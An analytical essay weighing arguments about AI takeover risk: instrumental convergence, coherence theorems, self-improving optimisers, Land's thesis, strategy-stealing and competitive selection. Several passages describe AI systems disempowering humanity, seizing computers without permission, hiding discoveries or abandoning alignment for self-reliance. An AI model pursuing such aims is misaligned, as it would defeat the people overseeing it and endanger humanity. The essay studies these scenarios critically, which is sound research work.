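The commenter is right that the mere possibility of a safe AI is not reassuring. However, the gas explanation works because closing a door does not sort the particles. Training does sort plans, since it makes a system more likely to produce whatever its trainers reward, and language models start from text that people wrote. It remains uncertain whether training favours plans that are safe or plans that look safe to the trainers.

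Turner suggested that someone might reasonably hold the weaker conjecture that training hard for success tends, by default, to produce systems that choose dangerous plans, largely because unsafe plans are so common. This is a claim about training, so experiments can provide evidence for or against it.

### What happened with the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis has long been used as an example in this debate. It dates from 1859 and concerns where a particular function equals zero, and therefore how the prime numbers are spread out. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky is usually credited with the idea that a machine asked to prove the hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recalls the version in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where the machine turns the solar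 system into computing hardware. In the exchange about chess, *Against Instrumental Convergence* cited Bostrom's machine because its plans extend beyond mathematics even though its goal is purely mathematical.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the communities that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the proof is correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the proof.

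*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement in which Alpöge describes steering the search towards combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a magazine report that contrasted the months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October mathematical results, most of which came from a single prompt.

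So a task that mathematicians had failed at for 167 years could be done without taking over anything. In Turner's terms, a safe plan existed and the tax was low enough for Alpöge and Claude to find it. This counts against a broad version of the argument from plans, on which almost any success at a sufficiently hard task would be lethal. A harmless success should greatly surprise someone who expected 99% of successes at this task to be catastrophic, but it should hardly change the mind of someone who expected 5%.

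Bensinger could reasonably reply that he was talking about ambitious technology. A proof, like a fine sonnet, can be rare among possible strings of symbols without giving its author control over anything else. Copying a brain would presumably take laboratories, materials and a long series of experiments. But this reply changes what "hard" means. The tasks to worry about are now those that need a lot of control over the physical world, and some extremely difficult tasks don't need that control.

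Checking the proof also had a natural end, though an agent with no other goal might go on checking it for ever, like Bostrom's paperclip maker. The mathematicians who checked Alpöge's proof had other uses for their time and computers, and they announced the result within about a day, after running several programs.

The proof does not test Minsky's machine, however. That machine has one final goal and can seize the Earth. Claude was helping a mathematician with a problem the mathematician had chosen, and nobody has suggested that it could have taken over the world's computers if it had tried. The result also doesn't show that extra computing power was useless. Grey Enlightenment's blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge didn't disclose how much Anthropic supplied. If a company provides the computers, the AI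 has less reason to seize them, and we learn little about what it would do if the company refused.

Yudkowsky saw the proof as a warning for a different reason. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, he wrote that the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Williams thought this was possible, but also that skill at mathematics and coding might not carry over very far to other kinds of work. Both possibilities concern how capable AI systems are becoming, and are compatible with any view of what goals those systems will have.

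### Would strong optimisation produce agents anyway?

Even if convergence needs an agent, that would be little reassurance if strong optimisers tended to become agents. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives three reasons to expect superhuman AI systems to be goal-directed, before challenging the wider case. The first is that goal-directed behaviour is valuable, for instance economically. The second is that training may produce it unintentionally. The third is that "coherence arguments" may imply that a system with some goal-directedness will become more goal-directed over time.

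The best-known coherence argument uses a money pump, which Omohundro illustrated with a traveller driving in circles. Suppose an agent prefers coffee to tea, cocoa to coffee, and tea to cocoa, and will pay a penny to swap any drink for one it prefers. Starting with tea, it pays a penny for coffee, another for cocoa and a third to get its tea back. If it began with £10, a trader could repeat this cycle 333 times and leave it with the same tea and one penny.

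The agent can escape by dropping any one of the three preferences. Avoiding such loops is one of four conditions in a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's preferences between gambles meet all four, it chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average utility of the possible outcomes. According to Tarsney, Yudkowsky and others argue from this that agents that don't maximise expected utility are open to certain losses. Because optimisation penalises those losses, they conclude, any sufficiently optimised agent will look like an expected-utility maximiser.

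Tarsney doubted this, and referred to criticisms by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales. Thornley mainly criticised another of the four conditions, completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or to be exactly indifferent between them. Someone choosing between a week in the mountains for £500 and a week by the sea might have no preference. If they were exactly indifferent, raising the price of the mountains to £520 would make them prefer the sea. Often it doesn't, although they would rather pay £500 than £520 for the same week.

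No utility function can represent these preferences. It would have to give the sea the same value as the mountains at £500 and the same value as the mountains at £520, while ranking the first mountain holiday above the second. The traveller might swap the £500 holiday for the sea and then swap the sea for the £520 holiday, ending up with a holiday they like less than the one they started with. Thornley pointed out that they can prevent this by never choosing an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. A traveller who follows this policy refuses the mountains at £520 after giving them up at £500, and so avoids the loss without maximising expected utility.

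Bales also rejected the inference from "advanced AI will avoid exploitation" to "advanced AI will act as if it maximised expected utility". The version that relies on training has a further gap, because training can only remove losses that occur during training. If nobody offers the tea drinker this sequence of swaps during training, nothing pushes it to give up its circular preferences.

The argument also assumes much of what it is supposed to establish. Going round the loop is a loss only because the agent wants to keep its pennies. If we said that it enjoyed swapping drinks, the swaps might be worth 999p to it, and we could write down a utility function on which it never made a mistake. We can call its behaviour a mistake only if we already know something about what it is trying to achieve. Coherence arguments may therefore explain why an agent with conflicting goals would become more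 consistent, which is roughly how Grace states the point, but they give no reason to think that a system without goals would acquire some.

Grace's other two reasons don't depend on money pumps. Tarsney thought it far from obvious that a sufficiently capable AI must be an agent, but thought people would probably choose to build increasingly agent-like systems, because a system that carries out complex plans by itself can replace human labour. *Agents are dangerous*, an introductory web page, argues that this choice is risky because an agent that can search for ways to reach any goal is limited only by its model of the world, and so can optimise anything the model covers. A company that wants one system to deal with whatever problems come up wants that breadth.

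## The argument that self-improving optimisers come out on top

Suppose that most AI systems never become agents. An argument that circulated on AI safety forums in 2023 holds that this would hardly matter, because the few that did would end up more capable than all the others. It concerns "capable optimisers", superhumanly capable minds that knowingly pursue a goal, and it has six premises:

1. Capable optimisers can exist.
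2. People will be able to build them.
3. It is very hard to predict whether a new AI system will be one.
4. The most advanced AI systems of the future will probably be capable optimisers.
5. Capable optimisers have an incentive to disempower humanity.
6. People need one whose goals match theirs before anyone creates one whose goals don't.

The sixth premise is really the conclusion. The argument is about agents, because a capable optimiser has to know its goal. It gives no reason to think that natural selection or gradient descent would defeat anyone. The other premises leave open whether people could stop a system that had an incentive to disempower them. The argument's author thought they might do so for a short time, but that it would take quick insight and large-scale coordination.

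The fourth premise contains most of what is new. Suppose there are 100 AI systems, and 99 of them do what their developers built them to do. The other one tries to improve itself and gather resources, and is capable enough to succeed. That one probably has the best chance of becoming the most capable of the 100. So if 99% of AI systems are not optimisers, it doesn't follow that we are 99% safe. If each new system independently had a 1% chance of being a capable optimiser, developers would build 100 systems on average before the first one appeared. Cutting the chance to 0.1% would raise the average to 1,000, which would give researchers longer to work on the problem but wouldn't remove it.

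The author compared this with evolution. Humans outcompeted almost every other animal because they could add to their own abilities with tools and general intelligence, and one such species was enough. This fairly illustrates how a rare trait can come to dominate. But the author also thought that most humans aren't really optimisers, because their goals are too vague and changeable. Humans are therefore the best example of a self-improver coming out on top, but they mostly don't fit the argument's definition of an optimiser.

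### How much improvement is enough

The phrase "capable enough to succeed" assumes a lot. Wanting to improve is no advantage to a system that can't, and even a system that can improve may not improve by much. Suppose the self-improver starts out a tenth as capable as its best rival:

| Self-improver's gain at each step | Rival's gain at each step | When the self-improver overtakes |
|---|---|---|
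| 5% | None | After 48 steps |
| 5% | 3% | After 120 steps |
| 5% | 5% | Never |
| Half its original capability, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on | None | Never |

In the last row, the system approaches double its original capability but never reaches it, much as the company's design system levelled off when its gains kept halving. The system has the same motive to improve itself in every row, so the returns to self-improvement matter as much as the motive.

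The second and third rows are more realistic than the first, because developers also improve the other 99 systems and have strong commercial reasons to do so, even if those systems have no interest in improving themselves. If the self-improver discovers a better training method and its developers notice, they can use it on everything else they build. The motive to self-improve gives a system a lasting advantage only if it leads the system to do something that developers can't or won't do for its rivals, such as taking over computers without permission or keeping its discoveries secret.

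### Evidence from AI companies

AI systems already help to build their successors, so there is some evidence about how much this speeds up progress. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but thought the true figure could easily be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

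Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work. Outsiders also can't easily check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

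Progress at twice the old pace becomes runaway progress only if the pace keeps rising, and how fast it rises depends on how much progress each further doubling takes. Suppose each one takes as much progress as two years at the old pace produced. At today's doubled pace, the next doubling takes a year. The one after that takes six months and the one after that three months, so the pace would grow without limit within two years. Now suppose the next doubling takes the same amount of progress, but each later one takes twice as much as the one before. Every doubling then takes a year, which is very fast but gives people much more time to react. We can't tell from a single estimate of the current pace which of these cases is closer to the truth.

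Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In support of that condition, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help.) Linch (2026), however, argued in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that research has steep diminishing returns, because people find the easiest ideas first and every experiment draws on the same limited computing power. Linch concluded that AI must already be speeding up the research work by far more than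 a factor of two. If that is right, the next doubling of overall progress will also need much more than a doubling of research work.

None of this is quite the situation the argument describes. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026), people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. A company made up of people and machines is improving itself, and it would do so even if none of its models wanted to improve. Faster improvement is also different from an attempt to seize power. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. The evidence makes large returns more believable, but it shows little about whether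 a system that wanted to improve would pull ahead of systems that didn't.

### Land's thesis

Under the 2023 argument, the winner could have almost any goal. Nick Land thought that competition would also determine the winner's goal, because an intelligence devoted to improving itself will outcompete one that serves any other purpose. In his view, the means on Omohundro's list are therefore the only final goals that last.

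One of Land's reasons, which *Of Machines and Monkeys* reproduces, is that nature has never produced a final value "except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value". Parental love is a plausible example. It presumably spread because it helped genes survive, and parents now value their children for their own sake. Malcolm Pollack accepted that Land might be right, but replied that if nature has no purpose of its own, people are free to choose any goals they like, including loving their neighbours.

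The example also counts against Land's conclusion. If evolution turned means into ends, it did so many times, producing love, curiosity, and a taste for sugar. People still pursue some such ends when they no longer serve the function that explains them, as when people have sex for pleasure while using contraception. This is evidence that final goals can vary and can persist without their original function, roughly as we would expect if the orthogonality thesis were true.

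Land's other reason is about what a thinking being can consistently want. In a standard thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he is against killing now. Land's pill would instead make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, and might also change his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. Land thought Gandhi could only take the pill or refuse it, and that refusing would be self-defeating because it means trusting something more than intelligence as a guide to what is right. A critic pointed out that Gandhi could also look for a different way to become more intelligent that puts less of what he values at risk, or first think harder about what preserving his values would involve. This seems right, and neither option requires Gandhi to stop thinking.

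### The cost of a fixed goal

The pseudonymous writer lumpenspace defended a version of Land's thesis in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026). The essay accepts that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it, and that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist. It rejects the expectation that a system able to reflect on and improve itself would keep a trivial goal it happened to pick up in training.

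The reason is that a fixed goal puts a system at a disadvantage. A paperclip maximiser needs a stable concept of a paperclip while its understanding of physics changes completely. The essay compares this to maintaining a layer of translation between physical reality and a human-sized idea about bent wire. The maximiser also has to keep caring about paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident, and reject changes to its motives that would make it more competitive. Meanwhile, it has to defend itself against rivals that pursue capability directly. In a ruthless enough competition, a system without the translation layer might win.

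How much this matters depends on whether the computing that translation takes grows with the agent. If it takes one unit whatever the agent's size, an agent with 100 units uses 1% of them on translation and an agent with a million uses 0.0001%, so the disadvantage would practically disappear as the agent grew. It would persist only if the computing needed grew along with the agent, and the essay doesn't show that it would.

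The rival, which wants to maximise intelligence, also has to maintain a concept of its goal. One critic observed that there are endless ways to become more intelligent, just as there is always more mathematics in more directions. The rival has to decide what counts as more intelligence, and its answer may change as it learns. "Intelligence" is surely harder to define than "paperclip", so it isn't obvious which system has to do more work to restate its goal as its concepts change.

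People are the essay's main example of goals that change as minds become more powerful. An urge to explore the next valley has become an urge to map the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. This is some evidence that goals are not perfectly rigid. But human goals have broadened in many directions, including Las Vegas, which the essay itself mentions, and few people treat their own intelligence as the purpose of everything else.

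The essay also addresses what it calls the real crux, that a system with a trivial goal may only need to win once. Such a system could gain a decisive lead, become a singleton and then prevent any rival from developing. The essay replies that ruling for ever is a hard intellectual problem, since the ruler must watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own descendants. This shows that a singleton would need intelligence, but not that it would have to want intelligence for its own sake.

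Unusually for this debate, the essay lists what would count against it:

- Increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets even when their understanding of the world changes greatly.
- Systems that modify themselves protect arbitrary inherited goals, without drifting towards a general desire for more options.
- In complex environments, agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow goals.
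- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals in people or AI systems.
- A singleton locks in a trivial goal before selection can act on it. (The essay says that this would make its view much less comforting, even if the view held in the long run.)

The first and fourth conditions test whether goals stay fixed, but a system's goal might simply change from paperclips to stamps. Only the third directly tests whether systems devoted to intelligence come out on top. One broadly sympathetic commenter had trouble making the essay's view concrete enough to bet on.

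### Intelligence as a means

An agent that wants paperclips can want intelligence as an instrumental goal. It could spend a billion years improving itself and start making paperclips only when it had nothing more to gain by waiting. Until then, a rival that valued intelligence for its own sake might do exactly the same things, and competition could hardly favour one over the other. (This is an example of strategy-stealing, in which an agent copies a rival's way of gaining influence in order to use it for different ends.)

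An agent that wanted only to make paperclips might even fill space with thinking machines. A heap of paperclips can't respond to a threat, and a machine ten light years from the centre would have to wait twenty years for a reply. An agent that expected surprises would therefore put capable decision-makers near everything it wanted to protect. Keeping them all working towards paperclips would be difficult, but an agent devoted to intelligence would also have to stop its distant parts from becoming rivals.

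The essay grants that an agent can pursue intelligence without valuing it for its own sake, but replies that selection also depends on whether an agent's motives survive reflection and unexpected events. This is fair up to a point, but the whole argument then depends on how much of a disadvantage it is to keep a fixed goal, which nobody has measured.

### When thinking doesn't pay

Land's thesis also assumes that more intelligence is always an advantage. But thinking takes energy and time, so selection can work against a system that thinks more than its environment rewards. Suppose two designs of space probe use their leftover energy to copy themselves. The simple design collects 100 units. The clever one collects 120 but uses 30 on thinking, leaving 90, so the simple design spreads faster. If cleverness let the second design collect 150 units, it would have 120 left and would spread faster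 than the simple one.

One critic of Land's position suggested that the winners might be "locusts", probes with just enough intelligence to copy themselves across the universe and consume whatever energy they find. A commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* made a similar point about ants, which are very successful because they fit their surroundings well. Software agents that copied themselves using very few resources, and copied useful techniques from one another, might do better still by being numerous, varied and fast, and like the weed that outcompetes a crop, they wouldn't need to represent a goal.

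Defenders of Land replied that intelligence brings in energy as well as using it, and that humans, who do the most thinking of any species on Earth, have abilities that no ant colony has. In reply to the comment about ants, lumpenspace wrote that people could easily change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. Another defender expected the winning side in a conflict to combine many kinds of system, including some very intelligent ones. These replies make it plausible that intelligence will remain an advantage while there are new sources of energy to discover. They are less convincing about a future with nothing left to discover, where a good enough design that takes few resources to copy might beat a highly intelligent one.

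### Possible minds and likely minds

Other critics thought the essay was attacking a claim nobody makes, since the orthogonality thesis is only about which minds can exist. Yudkowsky also states a strong form of the thesis, that building an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of pursuing the goal itself. One critic argued that even this is about what someone who deeply understood intelligence could design from scratch. It doesn't imply that every goal is equally likely to emerge from training or from a struggle between rivals, a claim the critic called trivially false.

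The critic is right about the thesis, but people do draw stronger conclusions from it. Someone in the same discussion had polled readers on what it implies, and 14 of the 16 who answered chose the option that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. The sample is tiny and informal, but it suggests that some people do hold the belief the essay argues against. To distinguish it from the thesis, the essay's author calls the claim that trivial goals are a plausible result of realistic training and competition "empirical orthogonality".

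The disagreement has limited bearing on the 2023 argument. If Land were right, the most capable system would want more intelligence instead of more paperclips, but it would need energy, matter and computers either way. When a commenter warned that a self-aware AI might come to value itself above people, lumpenspace agreed that peaceful coexistence was unlikely.

### Values that change with understanding

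The essay borrows some of its case from Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher who holds a more moderate view. Taylor contrasts orthogonality with what she calls diagonality, the idea that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. She rejects both diagonality and the strong form of orthogonality in favour of her own "obliqueness thesis", that agents' values tend to change as they become more intelligent but don't all converge. She thinks minds don't divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with thought, and values, which stay fixed.

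One of Taylor's arguments concerns what happens to an agent's goal when its understanding of the world changes. Suppose an agent wants every clock in the galaxy to strike noon at the same moment. It then learns about relativity, and finds that observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. Its original goal no longer picks out a definite state of the world. The agent might choose one frame of reference, or settle for clocks that agree when they meet, but the original goal doesn't determine which. Taylor doubts that there is a fully satisfactory way to translate old values into a new picture of the world, and says that a good solution would change her mind.

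Another argument is that one can often trade a belief for a value without changing what an agent does. Write P(w) for the probability of a possible world w, and U(a, w) for the utility of taking action a in that world. The agent chooses the action with the highest total of P(w) × U(a, w) over all the worlds. Now double the weight of every rainy world, divide all the weights by a constant Z so that they again add up to 1, and halve every utility in the rainy worlds. For the new probabilities P′ and utilities U′:

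P′(w) × U′(a, w) = P(w) × U(a, w) / Z

Every action's total shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of actions stays the same. For example, suppose a walker thinks the chance of rain is 1/3, and counts carrying an umbrella as a loss of 3 and getting wet as a loss of 12. Carrying the umbrella has an expected loss of 3 and leaving it at home has an expected loss of 4, so the walker takes it. A second walker thinks the chance is 1/2 but cares half as much about anything that happens in the rain. This walker's expected losses are 2.25 and 3, three quarters of the first walker's, so this walker takes the umbrella too.

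Taylor argues that if beliefs change with intelligence, and we can't tell from behaviour alone which parts of an agent are its beliefs, we shouldn't expect its values to be neatly separate and unchanging. She regards this as one of her weaker arguments. It has a gap, because an engineer might store goals and beliefs in different parts of a machine, and the two could stay separate even though an observer couldn't tell them apart from outside.

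She puts more weight on the limits of real minds. Maximising expected utility exactly takes far too much computation in a complicated world, so less intelligent agents rely on rough and partly inconsistent preferences. If greater intelligence makes those preferences more consistent, it changes them. Her model is logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements by letting many simple programs bet on them. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the starting assumptions, so different versions of the method can settle on different probabilities for them. She calls the relationship oblique because further reasoning changes these probabilities but doesn't fully determine them.

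Taylor guesses that values lie about three degrees from the diagonal, but admits that it isn't clear what question this answers. Her critics object that the failure to find a good translation so far is weak evidence that none exists. One critic also argues that if superintelligent systems can still end up with different values, which values they get matters as much as ever. Taylor partly disagrees, because she thinks people have less influence over the result than they hope.

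Obliqueness makes it harder to predict that a self-improving system will keep its original goal, even if it tries to, but the system still has reasons to seek resources. However the agent with the clocks decides to interpret "the same moment", it will need energy to keep them running and some way to stop people from resetting them.

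## Whether agents that keep their goals must lose

An agent with any goal besides growth has to spend something on that goal sooner or later, and it can't reinvest what it spends. When two groups compete for the same resources, one might spend part of its income each year on what it values while the other reinvests everything. If the second group always ends up with nearly all the resources, competition will eliminate every goal except growth, much as Land predicted, even if neither group attacks the other.

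### Spending against growing

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agents with goals start with 99% of all resources. They grow at 9% a year because they spend a little on what they value, and their rivals grow at 10%. With continuous compounding, the ratio between the two sides after t years is:

agents with goals / rivals = 99 × e^(−0.01t)

The shares become equal when t = ln 99 / 0.01, which is about 460 years. After roughly another 460 years, the agents with goals have only 1%. The result is very sensitive to how much growth they give up:

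| Growth given up each year | Share after 200 years | Share after 460 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 0.1 percentage points | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| 1 percentage point | 93% | 50% |
| 5 percentage points | 0.4% | Almost nothing |

But a small handicap is fatal only if growth continues for long enough, and nothing real could grow at 9% for 460 years. By then, the agents with goals would have nearly a billion billion times what they started with. Suppose instead that the two sides have claimed all the available resources after 200 years, and that neither can take what the other holds. Growth then stops with the agents with goals holding 93% of the resources, and they can spend as much as they like from then on without losing any of their share.

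They can do better still by postponing their spending. If they reinvest everything for 200 years, they keep their full 99%. This suits an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and doesn't mind when it gets them, but not one that wants to keep particular people alive, because those people need to eat in the meantime.

If agents can seize each other's holdings, the competition can continue after the unclaimed resources run out. If the rivals keep gaining at the same rate by conquest, they will have half of everything by year 460. But the agents with goals can also seize holdings, and they start with 99 times as much as their rivals. They would do best to use that advantage early, because it falls to about 13 times as much by year 200.

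### Copying a rival

Postponing spending is a form of strategy-stealing, since the agent copies its rival's methods to pursue its own goals. The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, where both players have the same moves available and an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any move, then follow that strategy as if they were the second player. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

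The proof fails for chess, where a player would sometimes rather pass than move. It also fails for Go when White gets extra points to make up for moving second, because the game is no longer symmetric.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) applied the idea to people competing with AI systems that have other goals. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much *flexible* influence, meaning influence that is useful for many different goals. If the assumption holds and people control 99% of resources, they can divide into 99 groups, each copying the strategy of the AI that controls the other 1%, and should expect to end up with 99% of the influence.

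This reasoning relies on a theorem that Jessica Taylor, who later proposed the obliqueness thesis, proved in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In these games, every player chooses an action and receives a share of a fixed total. The games are symmetric, meaning that if the players swap actions, they also swap shares. For any whole number k greater than 1:

if a coalition has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, it can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k

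To prove this, suppose a coalition has four of the six players, so k = 3. It splits into two pairs, and each pair independently copies the policy of the two opponents. All three pairs are in the same position, so each expects a third of the total, and the coalition expects two thirds. The argument holds even if nobody knows some important fact about the world, because whatever that fact is, it affects all three pairs equally.

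A small coalition has no such guarantee. Taylor described a game in which everyone picks a number and the players who chose the most popular one divide the total. If 51 of 100 players agree on a number chosen at random from 1 to 1,000, each outsider has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching it, so the 51 can expect at least 99.9% of the total. The theorem would therefore give little reassurance to people who had already lost their majority.

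Even a majority may get less than its proportional share. A commenter on *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* pointed this out, and another reader suggested a simple game that shows how it happens. Give five players $2 each and let each choose red or blue. Everyone in the larger group then pays $1 to everyone in the smaller group, unless all five chose the same colour. If two players form a team and choose different colours, they always come out ahead. The best the other three can do is split two to one, which leaves them with $5 of the $10 when their proportional share is $6. (Taylor's theorem guarantees them exactly half, because three fifths is more than a half but less than two thirds.)

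Taylor also noted that a coalition has to know its opponents' policy before it can copy it. In the real world, the best way to gain resources depends on where an agent is and what it already has. If a rival mines the asteroid next to it, an agent with no asteroid nearby can copy only the general method, which may be hard to infer from the rival's behaviour.

### When copying doesn't work

Christiano listed eleven possible problems with the assumption. One of the most important is that people are physically fragile. An AI that doesn't need air or food could start a pandemic or remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and people couldn't use the same attacks against it. People also find it hard to cooperate, and many obey laws and customs that a rival might ignore. The AI systems that work for people may also be less capable if making them safe means keeping them cautious or having a person approve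 their decisions.

These problems do different kinds of damage. If a pandemic destroyed half of what the agents with goals had at the start, and they then grew as fast as their rivals, they would permanently hold a 98% share. A rule that lowered their growth rate by one percentage point would leave them worse off than the pandemic within 200 years, though it seems much milder.

Christiano used the same distinction to answer an objection about patience. People who care less than an AI about the distant future will spend more now, which gives the AI an advantage in influencing that future. Christiano thought this might be a one-time advantage that left the basic dynamics unchanged. In the comments, Wei Dai wasn't sure it would happen only once, and thought even a single loss could forfeit much of the universe's potential value. In the growth model, losing half at the start is bearable, but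 losing 99% would leave the two sides almost equal.

Dai also thought that people would make mistakes that an ideal strategist would not, and might not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. An AI that deferred to their immediate wishes would repeat those mistakes, while one that overruled them would no longer be under their control. Christiano answered that the relevant wish is something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than "start a car company", and that an AI could use all its skill to carry it out. Dai replied that Christiano seemed to describe these wishes narrowly when arguing that the AI would be safe and broadly when arguing that it would be competitive. Christiano denied this but accepted a related worry, that people might hand their resources to some AI that seemed like a good idea at the time.

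The assumption is a poor prediction about people as they are now, but it is a good way to find out what would make a goal a disadvantage. If an agent with a goal loses to one without it, the winner must have done something that the loser couldn't or wouldn't copy. One reader of the post concluded from its own list of problems that the assumption was more or less false and not worth further thought, which seems too quick.

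Carelessness about successors' goals may give an agent an advantage. An agent that wants paperclips has to check that every copy and improved version of itself still wants them, and it may avoid sending copies far away in case they change. An agent that is happy for any successor to flourish can skip these checks and expand faster. Countries have often lost control of their colonies, but some of those colonies became very influential and extended the influence of the countries that founded them. Selection might therefore favour agents that preserve their goals fairly well but not perfectly. This argument doesn't require any agent to value growth for its own sake, but it does require checking to take enough time or resources to matter.

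*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a different disadvantage. Lineages of AI systems suffer random shocks. They can rely on people to restore them, which requires staying aligned, or invest in restoring themselves. As long as human help is valuable, alignment helps a lineage grow. As self-restoration improves relative to human help, the share of aligned systems in the fastest-growing lineage shrinks to zero. If lineages must use resources to gain the ability to restore themselves, the change is abrupt. Once that investment is productive enough, selection replaces alignment with self-reliance instead of keeping a mixture.

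Human help can also become less valuable even if no AI system gets better at looking after itself. If people can repair 1,000 systems a year, a damaged system has a 50% chance of repair when 2,000 are damaged, but only a 1% chance when 100,000 are. The type that grows fastest in the model is likely to win a long enough competition. As in the race between spending and growth, a slower type may still hold most of the resources if the competition ends early.

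### Expanding first and spending later

Carl Shulman argued that in a competition for the galaxies within reach, having a goal other than expansion would be almost no disadvantage. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. One wants to fill star systems with people leading happy lives, and the other wants only to expand as fast as possible. Both would send out probes that build copies of themselves. The first civilisation can program its probes to expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then to start creating happy people.

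A probe already needs an AI system, detailed star maps and a vast store of technical knowledge, so an instruction to pursue a goal later might increase its data by only one part in a billion. Because data is a small part of the probe, Shulman thought the instruction might slow it by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years, probes with the instruction would fall a hundredth of a light year behind the pure expanders. Chance differences, such as the distance to the next star or a collision with a meteorite, would matter far more.

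In an infinite universe with resources everywhere, this tiny handicap would eventually be decisive, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones. But the universe is expanding, and distant galaxies are moving away too fast for any probe to catch, so the race has an end. The agents with goals keep 93% when their race stops after 200 years for the same reason, but here the handicap is so small that they would lose practically nothing.

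The economist Robin Hanson had earlier modelled a race in which colonists burn most of what they reach to get to the next place sooner. Shulman accepted that the patient civilisation would have to match some of this waste early on. But as unclaimed space runs out, there is less to gain from going faster, and nobody who values happy lives has a reason to burn the last galaxies. Hanson agreed that this could work for a civilisation that controls a large part of the frontier and has enough foresight and self-control to wait. Shulman replied that patience is easier to program into a probe than to find in a human.

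The argument also requires the probes to keep the instruction intact for billions of years. Shulman pointed out that computers can compare several copies of their data and correct the errors. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a particular digit wrong, taking the majority answer reduces the chance of an error to about three in a million. This protects the text of a goal but not its interpretation, since a probe's understanding of "happy" could change even if the word is copied perfectly.

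### Rivals that want only to grow

Joe Carlsmith, who devised the six-premise argument about misaligned AI, gave a talk in San Francisco in July 2025 on whether good values can survive competition. He separated this from the question of whether people can compete as workers. A parent who hires a security guard relies on the guard's labour, but the parent still directs that labour out of concern for the children. Similarly, AI systems could do all the work in an economy while still serving human values, at least if people didn't gradually lose their influence over those systems.

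Carlsmith then distinguished two ways competition can be bad. In a wasteful conflict, every side would prefer a different outcome. Two countries in an arms race would both be better off with smaller arsenals, and two civilisations racing across space would both rather burn less fuel. The remedy is an agreement, which every side has a reason to want but which may be hard to make or enforce.

Good values may also be at a disadvantage even when there is no waste that everyone would like to avoid. Carlsmith's main example is a "locust", an agent that values growing and consuming resources for their own sake. It may be extremely intelligent, unlike the simple probes that some of Land's critics had in mind. Suppose that burning a whole galaxy would let an agent reach the next one 1% sooner. A civilisation that wants happy people and one that wants paperclips would both hate to do this, and could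 agree not to. The locust wouldn't agree, because it wants to burn galaxies.

Shulman's probes can copy the locust only while they value the speed they gain more than the galaxy they burn to get it, whereas the locust will sacrifice anything for speed. So Shulman's argument shows that having a goal is only a small disadvantage in itself, but not that an agent can match a locust without giving up much of what it values. An expanding civilisation that burns 90% of what it reaches to keep up may keep its share of the territory but have little left there to use.

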